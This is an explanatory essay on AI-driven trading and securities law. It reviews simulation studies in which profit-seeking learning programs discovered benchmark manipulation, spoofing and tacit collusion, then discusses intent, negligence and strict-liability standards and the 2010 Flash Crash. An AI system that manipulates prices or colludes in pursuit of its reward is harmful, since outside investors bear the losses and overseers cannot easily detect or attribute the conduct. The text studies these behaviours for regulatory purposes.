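*How Artificial Intelligence Will Shape Securities Regulation* (Rauterberg, 2025) describes an experiment much like this example, from Rauterberg's work with Michael Barr, Megan Shearer and Michael Wellman. Their simulated market had an order book, traders with private reasons to buy or sell and, in some versions, a market maker. The program's only goal was profit, and it traded in this market while holding a contract tied to a benchmark, the average price of all trades weighted by their size.

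The researchers trained two programs separately, one that chose from a fixed list of actions and one from a continuous range. Both learned to trade heavily at a loss, which moved the benchmark far enough for the contract to earn more than the trading lost. SEBI accuses Jane Street of making a similar trade-off on a much larger scale. Rauterberg thinks a person who deliberately traded as the programs did would plausibly have committed manipulation.

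The other traders had no reason to complain, because the program lost money trading with them. The losers were outsiders with financial positions tied to the benchmark. A regulator that waits for complaints from the market where the unusual trading happens might therefore receive none.

The experiment made manipulation fairly easy. In the version that Shearer and Rauterberg (2022) describe in *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark*, the other traders followed "zero-intelligence" strategies, simple rules that do not adapt to an opponent. None of them had a stake in the benchmark, so they had no reason to push the price back. The researchers had also given the program a contract that made distortion worth paying for.

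### Learning to spoof

Spoofing looks harder to learn, because it takes two orders in the right sequence. Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas (2023), in *Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms*, worked out when a market maker's program would arrive at it anyway. Their program chooses only among ordinary orders. Its score is its wealth minus a penalty for holding a large inventory, and it observes its own inventory and the tilt of the order book:

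tilt = (shares wanted at the best price − shares offered at the best price) ÷ (the sum of the two)

In the previous section's example, once the spoofer had placed the real order, buyers wanted 200 shares and sellers offered 200 at their best prices, so the tilt was zero. The spoof order added 1,000 shares at the best selling price and moved the tilt to −0.71.

Other traders' orders vary with the balance of buy and sell orders in the book. In Nasdaq data for April 2023, immediate sell orders for Apple shares arrived 0.606 times a second when the book was heavy with sell orders, and 0.058 times a second when it was heavy with buy orders. A program that needs to buy shares will therefore tend to buy them sooner if it has just placed a large sell order. Because the learning rule credits an action with the profits that follow it, it assigns the sell order a high estimated value even though that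 order made no money itself.

Cartea and colleagues found that, for every share they examined, the best strategy included spoofing within a certain range of inventory penalties. The program would spoof more often as the penalty became milder. A firm could make spoofing more likely by relaxing a risk setting that seems unrelated to manipulation.

In some situations the program does better if its large order is filled, because it can then quickly reverse the position on the other side of the tilted order book. This is awkward for American law because the court in *Coscia* separated spoofers from honest traders by asking whether they were ever willing to have the order filled, and for this program the answer would sometimes be yes.

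These results describe the strategy a successful learner would reach, but the paper did not test a program in a live market. They also assume that traders respond to a spoof order much as they would to a real one. The paper relaxes this assumption slightly by letting a spoof order sometimes fail to tilt the book. It matters more whether traders would keep responding after losing money to the same trick.

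### Whether a program could find a profitable strategy

Experiments differ in how much of the manipulation a program must discover for itself. Martínez-Miranda, McGroarty and Tsang (2016) gave their program ready-made manipulative actions, so it learned only when to use them. In *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026) let their program choose only how much to buy or sell, and asked whether it could find a profitable scheme from limited, noisy data.

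In the simulated market, a purchase of *v* units permanently raises the price by θ × *v*^0.1, and a sale lowers it by the same amount. One large trade therefore moves the price much less than many small trades of the same total size. Twenty purchases of one unit raise the price by 20θ, while a single sale of 20 units lowers it by only about 1.35θ. A trader can exploit this difference by buying in small pieces and selling all at once. The profit is limited by random price movements and by an extra trading cost that grows with the square of the order's size.

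The program traded in rounds of 21 steps and had to end each round with no shares. After 500 rounds of training, it bought for 20 steps and sold everything in the last one. The scoring probably helped it learn this pattern, since each purchase raised the score immediately and the rules forced the final sale. When the researchers reversed the sign of the part of the score that rewarded purchases, the program sold first and bought back at the end. It still had to learn how much to trade, but the influence of the scoring and rules makes the experiment weaker evidence of independent discovery than it first appears.

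The researchers compared the program with a conventional method, which uses past orders to estimate how trades move the price and then calculates the best scheme. They also calculated a scheme using exact knowledge of the market. The table gives average profit per round in ten-thousandths of the model's unit of money. In the first two rows, an asterisk marks a profit statistically distinguishable from zero.

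| Method | Low volatility | Medium volatility | Volatility taken from Microsoft shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning program, 500 rounds of training | 5* | 5* | 11 |
| Calculation with exact knowledge | 23* | 25 | 48 |
| Calculation from 5,000 past orders | 13 | 1 | −4,082 |
| Calculation from 500 past orders | −1,071 | −2,562 | −5,942 |

The conventional method failed whenever prices were noisy or data were scarce, because it estimated price impact inaccurately. At medium volatility, its estimate of the exponent from 500 past orders averaged 0.79, when the true value was 0.1. The learning program did better without estimating price impact, though its profits were tiny.

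At the volatility taken from real Microsoft data, no method made a profit distinguishable from luck. If the learning program's average profit of 11 is right, it would take roughly 6,000 rounds to distinguish it from luck. The paper assumes that a typical large order takes 0.39 of a trading day, so 6,000 rounds in one stock would take more than nine years. A firm trading hundreds of stocks could complete that many rounds far sooner, but the results could be combined only if the stocks all behaved alike.

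### Collusion without communication

Programs may also learn to compete less with each other. Suppose programs A and B both have information that a share priced at $10 is worth $11. Every 100 shares they buy between them raises the price by one cent, and both pay the final price.

| A buys | B buys | Price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,333 | 3,333 | $10.67 | $1,111 | $1,111 |
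| 2,500 | 2,500 | $10.50 | $1,250 | $1,250 |
| 3,750 | 2,500 | $10.63 | $1,406 | $938 |

If A and B hold back and buy 2,500 shares each, both earn more than under ordinary competition (the first row). But A can earn even more by buying 3,750 while B holds back, and B has the same incentive. Human traders might solve this problem by forming a cartel.

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, tested whether trading programs could learn to collude without communicating. They put two Q-learning programs into a simulated market with a market maker, a "noise trader" who bought and sold at random, and investors who responded only to price. Each program received the asset's current value and the previous period's price and value, then selected one of 15 trade sizes. Each version of the market ran 1,000 times, and each run continued until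 neither program's strategy had changed for a million periods.

When there was little random trading, the programs captured about 75% of the extra profit that a perfect cartel would have earned, and their profits were about 10% higher than under competition. The threat of retaliation sustained these profits. When the researchers forced one program to trade more heavily for a single period, both programs traded heavily in the next, which reduced both programs' profits, and then they went back to trading less. The extra profit fell to zero when the researchers removed the previous price from the information the programs received, which is good evidence that each program was reacting to the other through the price.

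When random trading was heavy, prices revealed too little for retaliation to work, yet the programs still earned extra profits because of a flaw in how they learned. If a large trade coincides with bad luck, it loses a lot of money, so the program sharply lowers its estimate of that trade's profit and seldom tries it again, which leaves the mistaken estimate uncorrected. If a large trade coincides with good luck, the program repeats it until the estimate comes back down. Over many periods, both programs come to avoid large trades that would have been profitable on average, and they both gain because the other does the same.

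Dou and colleagues call these two routes to collusion "artificial intelligence" and "artificial stupidity". In both, the market became less liquid and prices reflected less of the information the programs had.

### Would it happen in a real market?

The programs took between about 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle. At one trade a second, even 20 million periods would fill more than three years of trading days. Dou and colleagues answer that firms train programs in simulators, where such numbers are manageable. But their two programs learned alongside each other, while rival firms would normally train theirs separately, and it isn't obvious that those programs would fall into the same pattern. When Cartea and colleagues extended their spoofing model to two market makers, programs trained offline either coordinated or interfered with each other, depending on their starting inventories.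 Programs that kept learning while they traded did learn to coordinate.

Competition would also erode the profits. In Dou and colleagues' results, collusion weakens as the number of informed traders grows, and their model doesn't let newcomers enter to take the profit that the programs leave behind. *Deep Learning to Trade* (Gufler, Sangiorgi and Tarantino, 2025) used more advanced learning programs in a market calibrated to realistic data. These programs learned strategies similar in kind to the ideal one, but fell short of it when many of them traded together, because each program's random trials disturbed the prices from which the others were learning. This is evidence against collusion that depends on reading prices accurately, but less so against the mistaken caution that Dou and colleagues found, because noise caused that caution.

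Real rivals also study their losses and change their methods. A market maker that keeps losing money after large sell orders appear can stop reacting to them, and a fund that suspects someone is moving a benchmark can trade the other way. The simulations are therefore best read as showing which incentives a market contains, and they provide little evidence of how often a program would succeed in exploiting them.

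### Why the law may find no agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, applies to financial markets, but a violation requires an agreement. Enforcers usually prove an agreement with communications or other evidence of shared intent, and the programs in Dou and colleagues' experiment produce neither. An investigator would find two firms that each set a program to make money and never spoke to each other. American antitrust law generally allows competitors to watch each other's prices and respond, even if everyone else pays more as a result.

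The programs that retaliated look most like a conventional cartel, because each held back only as long as the other did. Those that had ruled out large trades did not respond to each other, so it is hard to say what an agreement between them would consist of.

Brown (2025), in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion". He argues that collusion requires a secret agreement, yet the Wharton paper's abstract rules out any "agreement, communication, or intent". He is right about ordinary usage and probably about current American law. But the economic findings do not depend on the word, and other investors would face thinner markets and less accurate prices even if the programs' behavior were not legally collusion.

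Manipulation law is unlikely to fill this gap. A program that holds back trades less, and every order it sends is genuine. Even Europe's effects-based test requires an order or trade that misleads people or produces an artificial price. The legal position would differ if the firms had agreed to use a program they knew would hold back, because then people would have made the agreement.

### What the owner knew

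In a manipulation case, much depends on what the people behind the program knew. The table shows how the state-of-mind requirement would apply to three owners of a spoofing program.

| What the owner did | US futures spoofing ban | SEC Rule 10b-5 | EU civil test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told the program to manipulate | Intent present | Scienter present | No intent needed |
| Ignored warning signs | Intent doubtful | Recklessness enough in many courts | No intent needed |
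| Could not have known | Intent absent | Scienter absent | No intent needed |

Coscia told his designer what he wanted, so his program was merely a tool and no element of the offence was missing.

Suppose a firm trained its program only to make money. Its compliance staff then report that the program's large orders fill 0.1% of the time and its small ones 35%, but the firm leaves it running because it is profitable. Nobody at the firm decided to cancel any particular order, so on a strict reading the firm lacks the intent that the spoofing ban requires. A prosecutor could reply that anyone who keeps running a program after learning what it does intends the result, and each further warning would strengthen that argument. Rules that also cover recklessness avoid the need to prove intent.

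If the owner tested the program sensibly and saw nothing wrong, scienter cannot be proved either. Rauterberg adds that the other main element of an American case, a "manipulative act", may be hard to prove against some learning programs. A European regulator could still bring a civil case based on the program's effects.

As this research spreads, fewer owners will be able to say they could not have known what their programs might learn. The conditions that Cartea and colleagues derived are simple enough for a firm to check against its own market's order book. A firm that scores a program on its trading and a benchmark contract together can now consult published evidence of what the program may learn. Skipping the tests would not automatically be reckless, but it would become harder to defend.

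The best-known enforcement cases over trading programs, including those against Coscia, Sarao and Athena, concerned strategies that people had specified, and no prominent case has yet centered on one that a program learned. This is weak evidence about how common learned manipulation is, because a program that learned to spoof could leave a trading record much like Coscia's.

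## Liability without intent: negligence, strict liability and tests of harm

A legal system can hold a program's owner liable for harm that nobody intended. It can punish recklessness, as many American courts already do under Rule 10b-5, or negligence, which is a failure to take the care that a reasonable firm would take. It can also impose strict liability, which makes the owner liable for the harm no matter how careful the owner was.

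### One malfunction under four standards

Suppose a trading firm with $20 million of capital has tested a program on five years of market data. One morning an exchange's data feed starts repeating old prices, which never happened in those five years. The program misreads the prices and sells heavily, and other firms' programs sell in response. After three minutes a trader switches it off and prices recover. By then, investors unconnected to the firm have sold shares for $50 million less than they would have received a few minutes earlier.

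| Standard | What a regulator or investor must prove | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Someone at the firm meant to mislead others or distort the price | Not liable |
| Recklessness | Someone ignored a known or obvious danger | Not liable, unless staff had brushed aside a warning |
| Negligence | A reasonable firm would have taken a precaution that this one did not | Uncertain |
| Strict liability | The program caused the losses | Liable for $50 million, with $20 million to pay it |

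The result under negligence is uncertain because it depends on a probability that nobody knew. *The Failure of Liability in Modern Markets* (Yadav, 2016) uses Judge Richard Posner's economic version of the standard, under which a reasonable firm takes a precaution if it costs less than the harm it can be expected to prevent. If a fault like this had a 1% chance of happening in any year, the expected harm was $500,000 a year, so a firm that didn't spend $100,000 a year to compare the feed with a second one was negligent. If the chance was 0.1%, the expected harm was only $50,000 a year and the same omission was reasonable.

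### Yadav's case against all three kinds of liability

Yadav groups recklessness with intent and argues that none of the usual standards works for algorithmic markets. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A program that trades in microseconds must follow instructions written in advance. No designer can foresee every state of the market, so some error is unavoidable.
2. Markets are tightly linked and many programs respond to news in similar ways, so a small error can cause losses far larger than the firm that made it.
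3. Rules about intent do not reach errors. They also miss traders who disrupt the market in the course of a legitimate strategy, for example by sending and cancelling floods of orders to get a better place in the queue.
4. A lenient negligence standard leaves firms free to take dangerous risks that count as reasonable. A severe one creates more offenders than regulators can pursue, and it may push firms into riskier trading to recover the cost of complying.
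5. Strict liability presents careful firms with bills that they could not predict and cannot pay, so it neither deters them properly nor compensates the victims.
6. Liability therefore cannot control these markets by itself.

The fact that some error is unavoidable does not make reasonable care impossible to define. Negligence concerns precautions, and a firm can limit the damage from a fault whose cause it did not foresee. A cap on how much the program could sell in a minute would have limited the damage from the stuck feed and from many other faults. Yadav's main example of a malfunction, the broker Knight Capital, was also a fairly easy case to judge, because staff had not acted on emails warning of the defect.

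She cites a count of 18,520 very brief price spikes and crashes between 2006 and 2011 as a sign that errors are common. The count shows that abrupt price moves were common, but an order placed in good faith can also cause one if it is large for its market.

The fourth step is partly right. Enforcement is slow. The SEC took more than fourteen months to establish its case against Knight, and reportedly did so only after a whistleblower came forward. Less spectacular failures may well go unpunished. The claim that strict rules make firms trade more dangerously is weaker, because paying for controls doesn't make a risky strategy more profitable. High fixed costs are more likely to drive out small firms than to make them take more risks, except when a firm is so close to failure that it has little left to lose.

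On strict liability, Yadav compares a trading firm with a toy maker that expects 5% of its toys to be defective and can set money aside. A trading firm has no such figure. It would need only a rough estimate of how often its programs fail and how badly, not a forecast of each fault. But past failures are a poor basis for even a rough estimate, because a few rare failures probably cause most of the damage and firms keep changing their programs.

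Yadav's point about firms that cannot pay is stronger. At a 1% yearly chance of failure, the expected harm in the example is $500,000, but the firm can lose only its $20 million of capital, so its own expected cost is $200,000. It would buy a safeguard costing $100,000 but refuse one costing $300,000, even though the second would also be worth buying if the firm counted other people's losses. Strict liability would still deter the firm, but not enough. Yadav goes further and suggests that a firm facing ruin anyway might as well "go for broke". That would follow only if careful trading were about as likely to ruin the firm as careless trading, and she accepts that simpler strategies should lower the risk.

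Strict liability can also discourage useful activity. The market maker in the first section earned $4 each time it bought and sold 200 shares, so it would need 12.5 million such round trips to cover a $50 million bill. It would quote wider spreads or leave the market. Some widening would be healthy, because the price of trading would then include the cost of accidents. But other investors also benefit from a market maker's narrow spreads without paying it extra for them, so a rule that charges it for all the harm without crediting it for that benefit could leave too few market makers.

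### Tracing a loss to one program

Investors who seek compensation must prove what caused their loss, even under strict liability. Suppose investors lose $50 million when prices fall, and a faulty program's own sales explain a fifth of the fall, while the reactions of other programs explain the rest. The faulty program's owner might owe the full $50 million, on the ground that prices would not have fallen without those sales, or it might owe $10 million. To calculate the one-fifth share, an expert would have to estimate how prices would have moved without the program. That means guessing how every other program would have behaved, because trading records contain only the orders those programs actually sent.

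It is just as hard to say what the other firms should have done. Yadav points out that if their programs keep trading, they spread the false price, but if they stop, there may be nobody left to trade with. When a faulty Goldman Sachs program bought about 800,000 option contracts in seventeen minutes, other traders kept trading with it at a profit. She asks whether they contributed to the crisis and finds no ready answer.

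Official accounts of the 2010 flash crash show how hard it can be to establish what caused a market disruption. The SEC and the CFTC first traced the crash to a mutual fund's order to sell 75,000 futures contracts. Five years later the CFTC and the Justice Department pointed to orders placed by the trader Navinder Sarao, but academic critics disputed that these could have been the legal cause. The official report on the sudden swings in US Treasury prices in October 2014 listed several contributing factors and no single cause. Sarao's conviction for spoofing did not depend on whether he had caused the flash crash, but an investor suing him for losses in it would have had to prove that he did.

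Some failures are easier to trace. In the Goldman case, everyone soon knew whose orders had gone wrong, and attribution is fairly simple when one firm sends most of the orders in a share. Causation is hardest to establish in the market-wide collapses that do the most damage.

### Replacing intent with harm

Fletcher (2021) argues in *Deterring Algorithmic Manipulation* that American law should drop scienter from the definition of manipulation and look instead at the harm an algorithm does to the market. Her main reason is that rules based on intent deter algorithmic manipulation too weakly. She also doubts that making algorithms more transparent would solve the problem.

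One of Fletcher's examples is Amaranth, a hedge fund that held large positions in natural gas futures in 2006. According to CAIA, a professional association for investment analysts, Amaranth flooded the market with offers to sell in the last minutes of a contract's final day, which lowered the closing price and benefited its separate positions in gas swaps. The CFTC had incriminating messages from the fund's trader, but Fletcher approved of how both the agency's case and the court's inquiry looked beyond them. The example supports her proposal less than it might, because the intent was already well documented. Her proposal would matter more in a case like the benchmark experiment described earlier, where a program learned to move a price and its owner might not have known.

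A test based only on harm would make the firm with the stuck data feed a manipulator, because it distorted prices and cost other people $50 million. Most people would call that an accident. A law that treated accidents and deliberate manipulation as the same offense would lose a distinction that matters for punishment, if not for compensation.

Harm is also difficult to measure. The $50 million that sellers lost went mostly to whoever bought the shares cheaply, so the net loss to traders as a group was close to zero. The episode still did harm, because investors who expect such accidents will trade less or demand a discount, but that harm can't be measured from the trading record. Any estimate also depends on the price used as a baseline. In 2008 an old story about United Airlines' bankruptcy circulated as news, and its shares fell from about $12 to $3 before ending the day at $10.92. An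 investigator would have to decide whether the remaining $1.08 drop was harm from the false story or an ordinary day's movement.

Azzutti (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Market Manipulation*, recommends a harm-centred definition for EU law but acknowledges these difficulties. He discusses a definition from the legal scholar Matthijs Nelemans, under which trading is manipulative if it puts pressure on a price without adequate information to justify it. Read literally, this would cover the pension fund that pushed up the price by buying 50,000 shares with its members' contributions, because the fund knew nothing special about the company. A workable version would need an exception for people who just have money to invest, and manipulators would claim that it covered them. Azzutti accepts that regulators would have to define adequate information and that this would be difficult.

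### Asking what the firm did

The alternative is to keep some element of fault but look for it in the firm's conduct. Scopino, who worked at the CFTC, ranks the possible mental-state requirements for trading cases from strict liability through negligence, recklessness and intent to specific intent, the aim of bringing about a particular result. An existing CFTC rule, Regulation 166.3, requires firms registered with the agency to supervise their business diligently, and Scopino applies it to the employees who set up, monitor and maintain automated trading systems. In the stuck-feed case, the CFTC would ask who was watching the program, what they could see and why they took three minutes to act, without having to attribute intent to the program. The rule has an obvious gap, since it does not bind unregistered firms that trade their own money.

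Azzutti would add two layers of liability to his new definition. In serious cases the trading firm itself would face criminal liability for recklessness. Once supervisors had identified suspicious trading, the firm would have to show that it had taken proper precautions and had a legitimate reason for the trades, and a firm that could not explain its own program would almost automatically be liable. This burden would give firms a strong reason to keep good records, but it is hard to reconcile with the presumption of innocence, which puts the burden of proof on the prosecution. It could also amount to a ban on some kinds of machine learning, because a firm may have tested a neural network thoroughly and still be unable to explain why the network made a particular trade.

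Azzutti's second layer is strict administrative liability, with a single EU-wide route for regulators and victims to bring claims. Insurance or an industry compensation fund would pay the victims, and because some of the harm would be unintended, he suggests capping fines and compensation. Insurance would work only if insurers could price the risk, and they would have little data for doing so. He also suggests making firms hand over their profits instead of paying large fines. That would work against a program that had learned to manipulate successfully, but the firm with the stuck feed probably lost money and would have no profits to hand over.

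Azzutti and Yadav would both make trading venues pay as well. Azzutti would hold a venue responsible if it neglected its own duties. Yadav would have exchanges cover whatever the trader could not, even if they had done nothing wrong, because they see trouble first and can halt trading. Under her plan, an exchange would owe the remaining $30 million in the example. This addresses the problem of firms that cannot pay, and it might make exchanges stricter with customers whose fees they want to keep. But much US share trading happens away from exchanges, and when a loss spreads across a dozen venues, it is unclear which should pay. Exchanges would also recover the cost through their fees, so careful traders would help cover losses caused by careless ones.

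### Market makers and hindsight

Any rule that attaches liability to harmful orders gives market makers a reason to leave a falling market, when other investors most need someone to trade with. A market maker that keeps quoting through a sudden drop will probably take part in some trades that look harmful afterwards, but it can avoid them by cancelling its quotes and waiting. Yadav notes that many fast traders withdrew in both the 2010 and the 2014 episodes even without this incentive. The risk of encouraging more withdrawals is probably the best reason for not basing liability on harm alone. Exempting market makers would not easily solve the problem, since spoofers often describe themselves as market makers too.

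Hindsight bias is likely to be a bigger problem in negligence cases than in the fraud cases where Yadav raises it, because the whole dispute is about what the firm should have foreseen. Once investigators know that a stuck data feed led to a $50 million loss, it seems an obvious thing to have tested for, even though it was one of thousands of possible faults the day before. Dated test plans help somewhat because they record what the firm considered in advance. Strict liability avoids the problem because nobody has to judge the firm's care, an advantage its critics tend to underrate.

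### Penalties for bad controls, and who gets the money

American and European regulators can already punish a firm for poor controls without proving that anyone meant harm. The SEC's Market Access Rule requires brokers to maintain reasonable controls over the orders they send, and the EU's RTS 6 imposes comparable duties on firms that trade algorithmically. The SEC used its rule to fine Knight $12 million, and to fine Morgan Stanley $4 million for letting a rogue trader exceed a daily limit by more than $300 million. The gap in the law for malfunctions is therefore much narrower than it appears from the debate about scienter. A gap remains when a program learns to manipulate despite controls that any reasonable regulator would have accepted.

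These penalties do much less for the people who lost money. The fine depends on the breach of the rule and need not match anyone's loss. The SEC can compensate harmed investors through Fair Funds, but only with money it collects from defendants. If it collected $12 million from the firm with the stuck feed, as it did from Knight, and distributed all of it, the investors would recover 24 cents for each dollar they had lost.

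They would struggle to sue for the rest. A claim under Rule 10b-5 requires scienter, and Yadav notes that private suits over market manipulation are extremely rare. Negligence law is not much help either, because American and English courts generally refuse to compensate strangers for purely financial losses.

An exchange's decision to cancel trades or let them stand can matter more than any of this. The exchanges cancelled Goldman's mistaken option trades, so the traders on the other side bore a loss. Knight's trades mostly stood, and it lost about $460 million, some 38 times its later fine, which nearly destroyed the firm. When the loss from an error falls mainly on the firm that made it, the firm already has a strong reason to be careful, and the case for new liability is weakest. The stuck-feed case is different because most of the loss falls on other people.

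### Proposals in Washington and Brussels

Choudhuri, in *Securities Regulation and Artificial Intelligence*, describes a 2023 American bill, known as FAIRR, that took up parts of these ideas. It would have made anyone deploying AI liable for the resulting violations unless they had taken reasonable steps to prevent them. Choudhuri calls this strict liability, but that defence makes it closer to negligence with the burden of proof reversed. In the stuck-feed case, liability would still depend on whether the firm's tests were good enough. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

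Choudhuri thinks blanket liability for users and developers would discourage useful innovation, and proposes that the SEC vary the standard according to the system's purpose, its autonomy and how much humans supervise it. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that if liability extended to the companies that supply AI, enforcers and private plaintiffs would pursue those companies because they were better known and seemed able to pay, even when the user was clearly to blame.

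When Azzutti finished his study in 2024, he saw no reform of the EU's manipulation ban coming. The existing civil ban already includes a test of effects, which is part of what Fletcher wants for the United States. The European Commission had also proposed an AI Liability Directive, under which courts would have presumed fault when a firm broke certain duties in the EU's AI Act. Azzutti thought it unclear whether the directive would cover trading programs, and in February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal.

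## How automated trading can destabilise a market

A disorderly market is one in which prices or trading break down for reasons unrelated to news about value. If a company loses its biggest customer and its shares fall 10% in a minute, that is ordinary volatility, because the company is worth less. The market is disorderly if the shares fall 10% because no buy orders are left in the order book, then recover twenty minutes later. People who sold in between got a bad price for a reason unconnected with the company.

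Wrongdoing can occur without disorder, as it did when Coscia's spoofing gained him a tick at a time. A market can also break down while every firm in it obeys the law. For example, an investor might sell to reduce risk, market makers might stop buying once they cannot afford to hold more, and the falling price might trigger small investors' standing orders to sell. An honest mistake can start the process too, as a Citigroup trader's did in European shares in May 2022.

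These distinctions are hard to apply while prices are falling. News and disorder often occur together, and the best evidence of disorder, a quick rebound, comes too late to help anyone decide whether to intervene.

### Selling that feeds on its own volume

A fund with a large position to sell often uses a program that keeps its sales at a fixed share of all trading, so it sells more when the market is busy. This makes sense if high volume means many willing buyers, but when the program's own sales create the volume, they cause it to sell even more.

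Suppose other investors trade 10,000 futures contracts a minute, and the program sells 9% of the previous minute's volume. Let *m* be the number of contracts that change hands as a result of each contract the program sells, counting the sale itself. Then:

volume this minute = 10,000 + *m* × 0.09 × volume last minute

| *m* | Volume per minute, once it settles | Program's sales per minute |
|---|---|---|
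| 1 | 10,989 | 989 |
| 5 | 18,182 | 1,636 |
| 10 | 100,000 | 9,000 |
| 12 | Never settles | Keep rising |

If every buyer keeps what they buy, *m* is 1 and the program does little harm. But a fast trader usually wants to sell a contract within seconds of buying it. If it sells to another fast trader, who sells to a third, and so on, the contract changes hands many times before it reaches an investor who wants to keep it. Economists call this "hot potato" trading. It raises *m*, and the program responds to the extra volume by selling faster, even though no new investor has arrived.

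Kyle, in *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash*, argues that this happened on 6 May 2010, when a program with a 9% volume target was selling American stock-index futures. *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010) interprets the official report on that day in much the same way. The arithmetic above is only a sketch, because nobody knows what *m* was, but it shows why a volume target is riskier than it looks. A price limit would break the loop by making the program stop selling once the price fell far enough.

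### Market makers with limited room

A market maker limits how much it holds, because a fall in the price could cost it far more than it earns from the spread. Suppose ten market makers will each hold up to 5,000 shares of a company, or 50,000 between them, and a fund sells 80,000 before other investors start buying. As the market makers approach their limits, they lower the prices at which they will buy, and eventually they stop buying. Each one that stops leaves more of the selling to the rest, who reach their own limits sooner. Firms that have never communicated can therefore stop buying within seconds of each other.

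In theory, market makers keep too little capacity to absorb a sudden large sale, because it costs money to be present in a market all the time. *The Flash Crash*, a 2017 study by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, discusses a model of this by Huang and Wang. In the model, the price must fall far enough to pay market makers for taking on more risk, even if the asset is worth the same as before.

### Linked markets and similar programs

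An S&P 500 future and a fund that holds the same 500 companies' shares should cost nearly the same. When heavy selling pushes the future's price below the fund's, arbitrageurs buy the future and sell the fund or the shares. This relieves the futures market but moves the selling into shares, where market makers can also absorb only a limited amount. If the arbitrageurs stopped, shares would be better protected, but futures would probably fall further.

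The falling share prices can then set off stop-loss orders, which are instructions to sell once a price drops to a chosen level. These orders add a second loop, in which each fall in the price produces more sales. A stop-loss order protects an investor reasonably well if few others have chosen a similar level.

Similarity between trading programs matters more generally. Suppose thirty firms rent a trading model from the same supplier, and the model sells when volatility passes a threshold. Each firm tests it on past data and finds that its own sales barely move the price. Each test is correct, but none covers a day when all thirty firms sell together. Gong argues that the danger from AI in finance depends less on how capable any one model is than on how alike the models are, how tightly their decisions are linked to execution, and how much infrastructure they share. That seems right, except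 that thirty programs would steady the market if they all bought when a price fell too low. Similarity is dangerous when the shared response is to sell into a fall or to stop trading.

### The Flash Crash, minute by minute

Most of these mechanisms appear in the joint report that CFTC and SEC staff published in autumn 2010. The report centres on the E-mini, a future on the S&P 500 index that trades only on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME). Each contract was worth about $55,000. On 6 May, bad economic news from Europe had unsettled investors, prices were volatile and the order book was already thinner than usual. The times below are New York time.

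| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | A mutual fund group starts selling 75,000 E-minis, worth $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it owns. Its program aims for 9% of the previous minute's volume and has no limit on price or time. |
| From 2:32 | High-frequency traders, longer-term investors and arbitrageurs buy the contracts. The arbitrageurs sell funds and shares at the same time. |
| 2:41–2:44 | High-frequency traders sell about 2,000 of the contracts they have accumulated, in competition with the fund. |
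| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade more than 27,000 contracts in fourteen seconds, mostly with each other. Their net purchases are only about 200. |
| 2:45:28 | Fewer than 1,050 contracts remain on the buying side of the book, under 1% of the morning's level. The exchange's systems pause trading for five seconds. |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, the price steadies and the E-mini begins to recover. |
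| 2:40–3:00 | In more than 300 shares and funds, over 20,000 trades take place at prices at least 60% away from those of 2:40. |
| About 2:51 | The fund's program finishes selling, while prices are rising. |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is back almost to where it was before the drop. |

The E-mini fell more than 5% in the four and a half minutes before the pause. By then the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, so it sold the other 40,000 during the recovery. The total size of the order alone therefore can't explain the crash. Who was willing to buy at that moment also mattered a great deal, and the short pause seems to have given buyers time to return.

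Most of the damage to individual shares came after the futures had started to recover. Buyers had withdrawn from many shares, but stop-loss orders and other sales by small investors kept arriving. Some of these orders traded against "stub quotes", placeholder prices far from the market that dealers never expected to trade at. Research by Madhavan, cited by Kirilenko and colleagues, found that the exchange-traded funds that fell to stub quotes were those whose trading was spread across more venues. Dispersed trading may therefore have made the collapse worse, but the evidence is only a correlation.

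### What the account records show

Kirilenko and colleagues had data that outside researchers rarely see. The exchange gave the CFTC a record of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, with codes for the buyer's and seller's accounts. More than 15,000 accounts traded. The researchers looked for accounts that bought and sold throughout the day but held little at any time, using three conditions:

- the account traded at least ten contracts on one of the three days before the crash;
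- its position at the end of the day averaged no more than 5% of its volume;
- its position during the day strayed from the closing one, on a root-mean-square average, by no more than 0.5% of its volume.

They labelled the sixteen busiest of these accounts High Frequency Traders and the rest Market Makers. They sorted the accounts by their behaviour on the three earlier days, so an account that traded differently on 6 May stayed in its group.

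| | 3–5 May (daily average) | 6 May |
|---|---|---|
| High Frequency Traders' share of volume | 34.2% | 28.6% |
| Market Makers' share of volume | 10.5% | 9.0% |
| High Frequency Traders' trades that took an existing offer | 49.9% | 46.6% |
| Market Makers' trades that took an existing offer | 35.0% | 32.5% |

The sixteen accounts traded more than usual on 6 May even though their share of volume fell, because total volume more than doubled. Slides on the same research, also called *The Flash Crash*, put total volume at 5.09 million contracts that day, against a daily average of 2.40 million before. For the sixteen accounts, that works out to roughly three-quarters more contracts than usual over the day as a whole.

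They did not hold larger positions, however. The High Frequency Traders' combined position never exceeded about 4,000 contracts on any of the four days, and the Market Makers' never exceeded 1,500. In the minutes before the crash, longer-term investors were trying to sell about 30,000 more contracts than other longer-term investors wanted to buy, which was more than either the High Frequency Traders or the Market Makers could have absorbed. A third group bought most of these contracts and was probably selling shares at the same time, which is how the selling pressure reached the stock market.

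To see whether the fast traders changed their behaviour, the researchers estimated this relationship for each second:

change in position = *a* + *b* × previous change + *c* × previous position + the sum of *β*ᵢ × (price change *i* seconds ago), for *i* from 0 to 20

A positive *β*₀ means that a group tends to buy in the same second that the price rises and sell in the same second that it falls. The High Frequency Traders had a positive *β*₀ and the Market Makers had a negative one, as textbook market makers should. During the crash, the Market Makers' pattern changed but the High Frequency Traders' did not.

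This result supports only the conclusion that these sixteen accounts did nothing unusual, although people sometimes cite it as clearing high-frequency traders of blame. A program that sells as prices fall adds to the fall even if it does so every day, and on 6 May these accounts sold about 2,000 contracts just as buyers were running out. The paper also cautions against inferring cause from the equation, because positions and prices affect each other.

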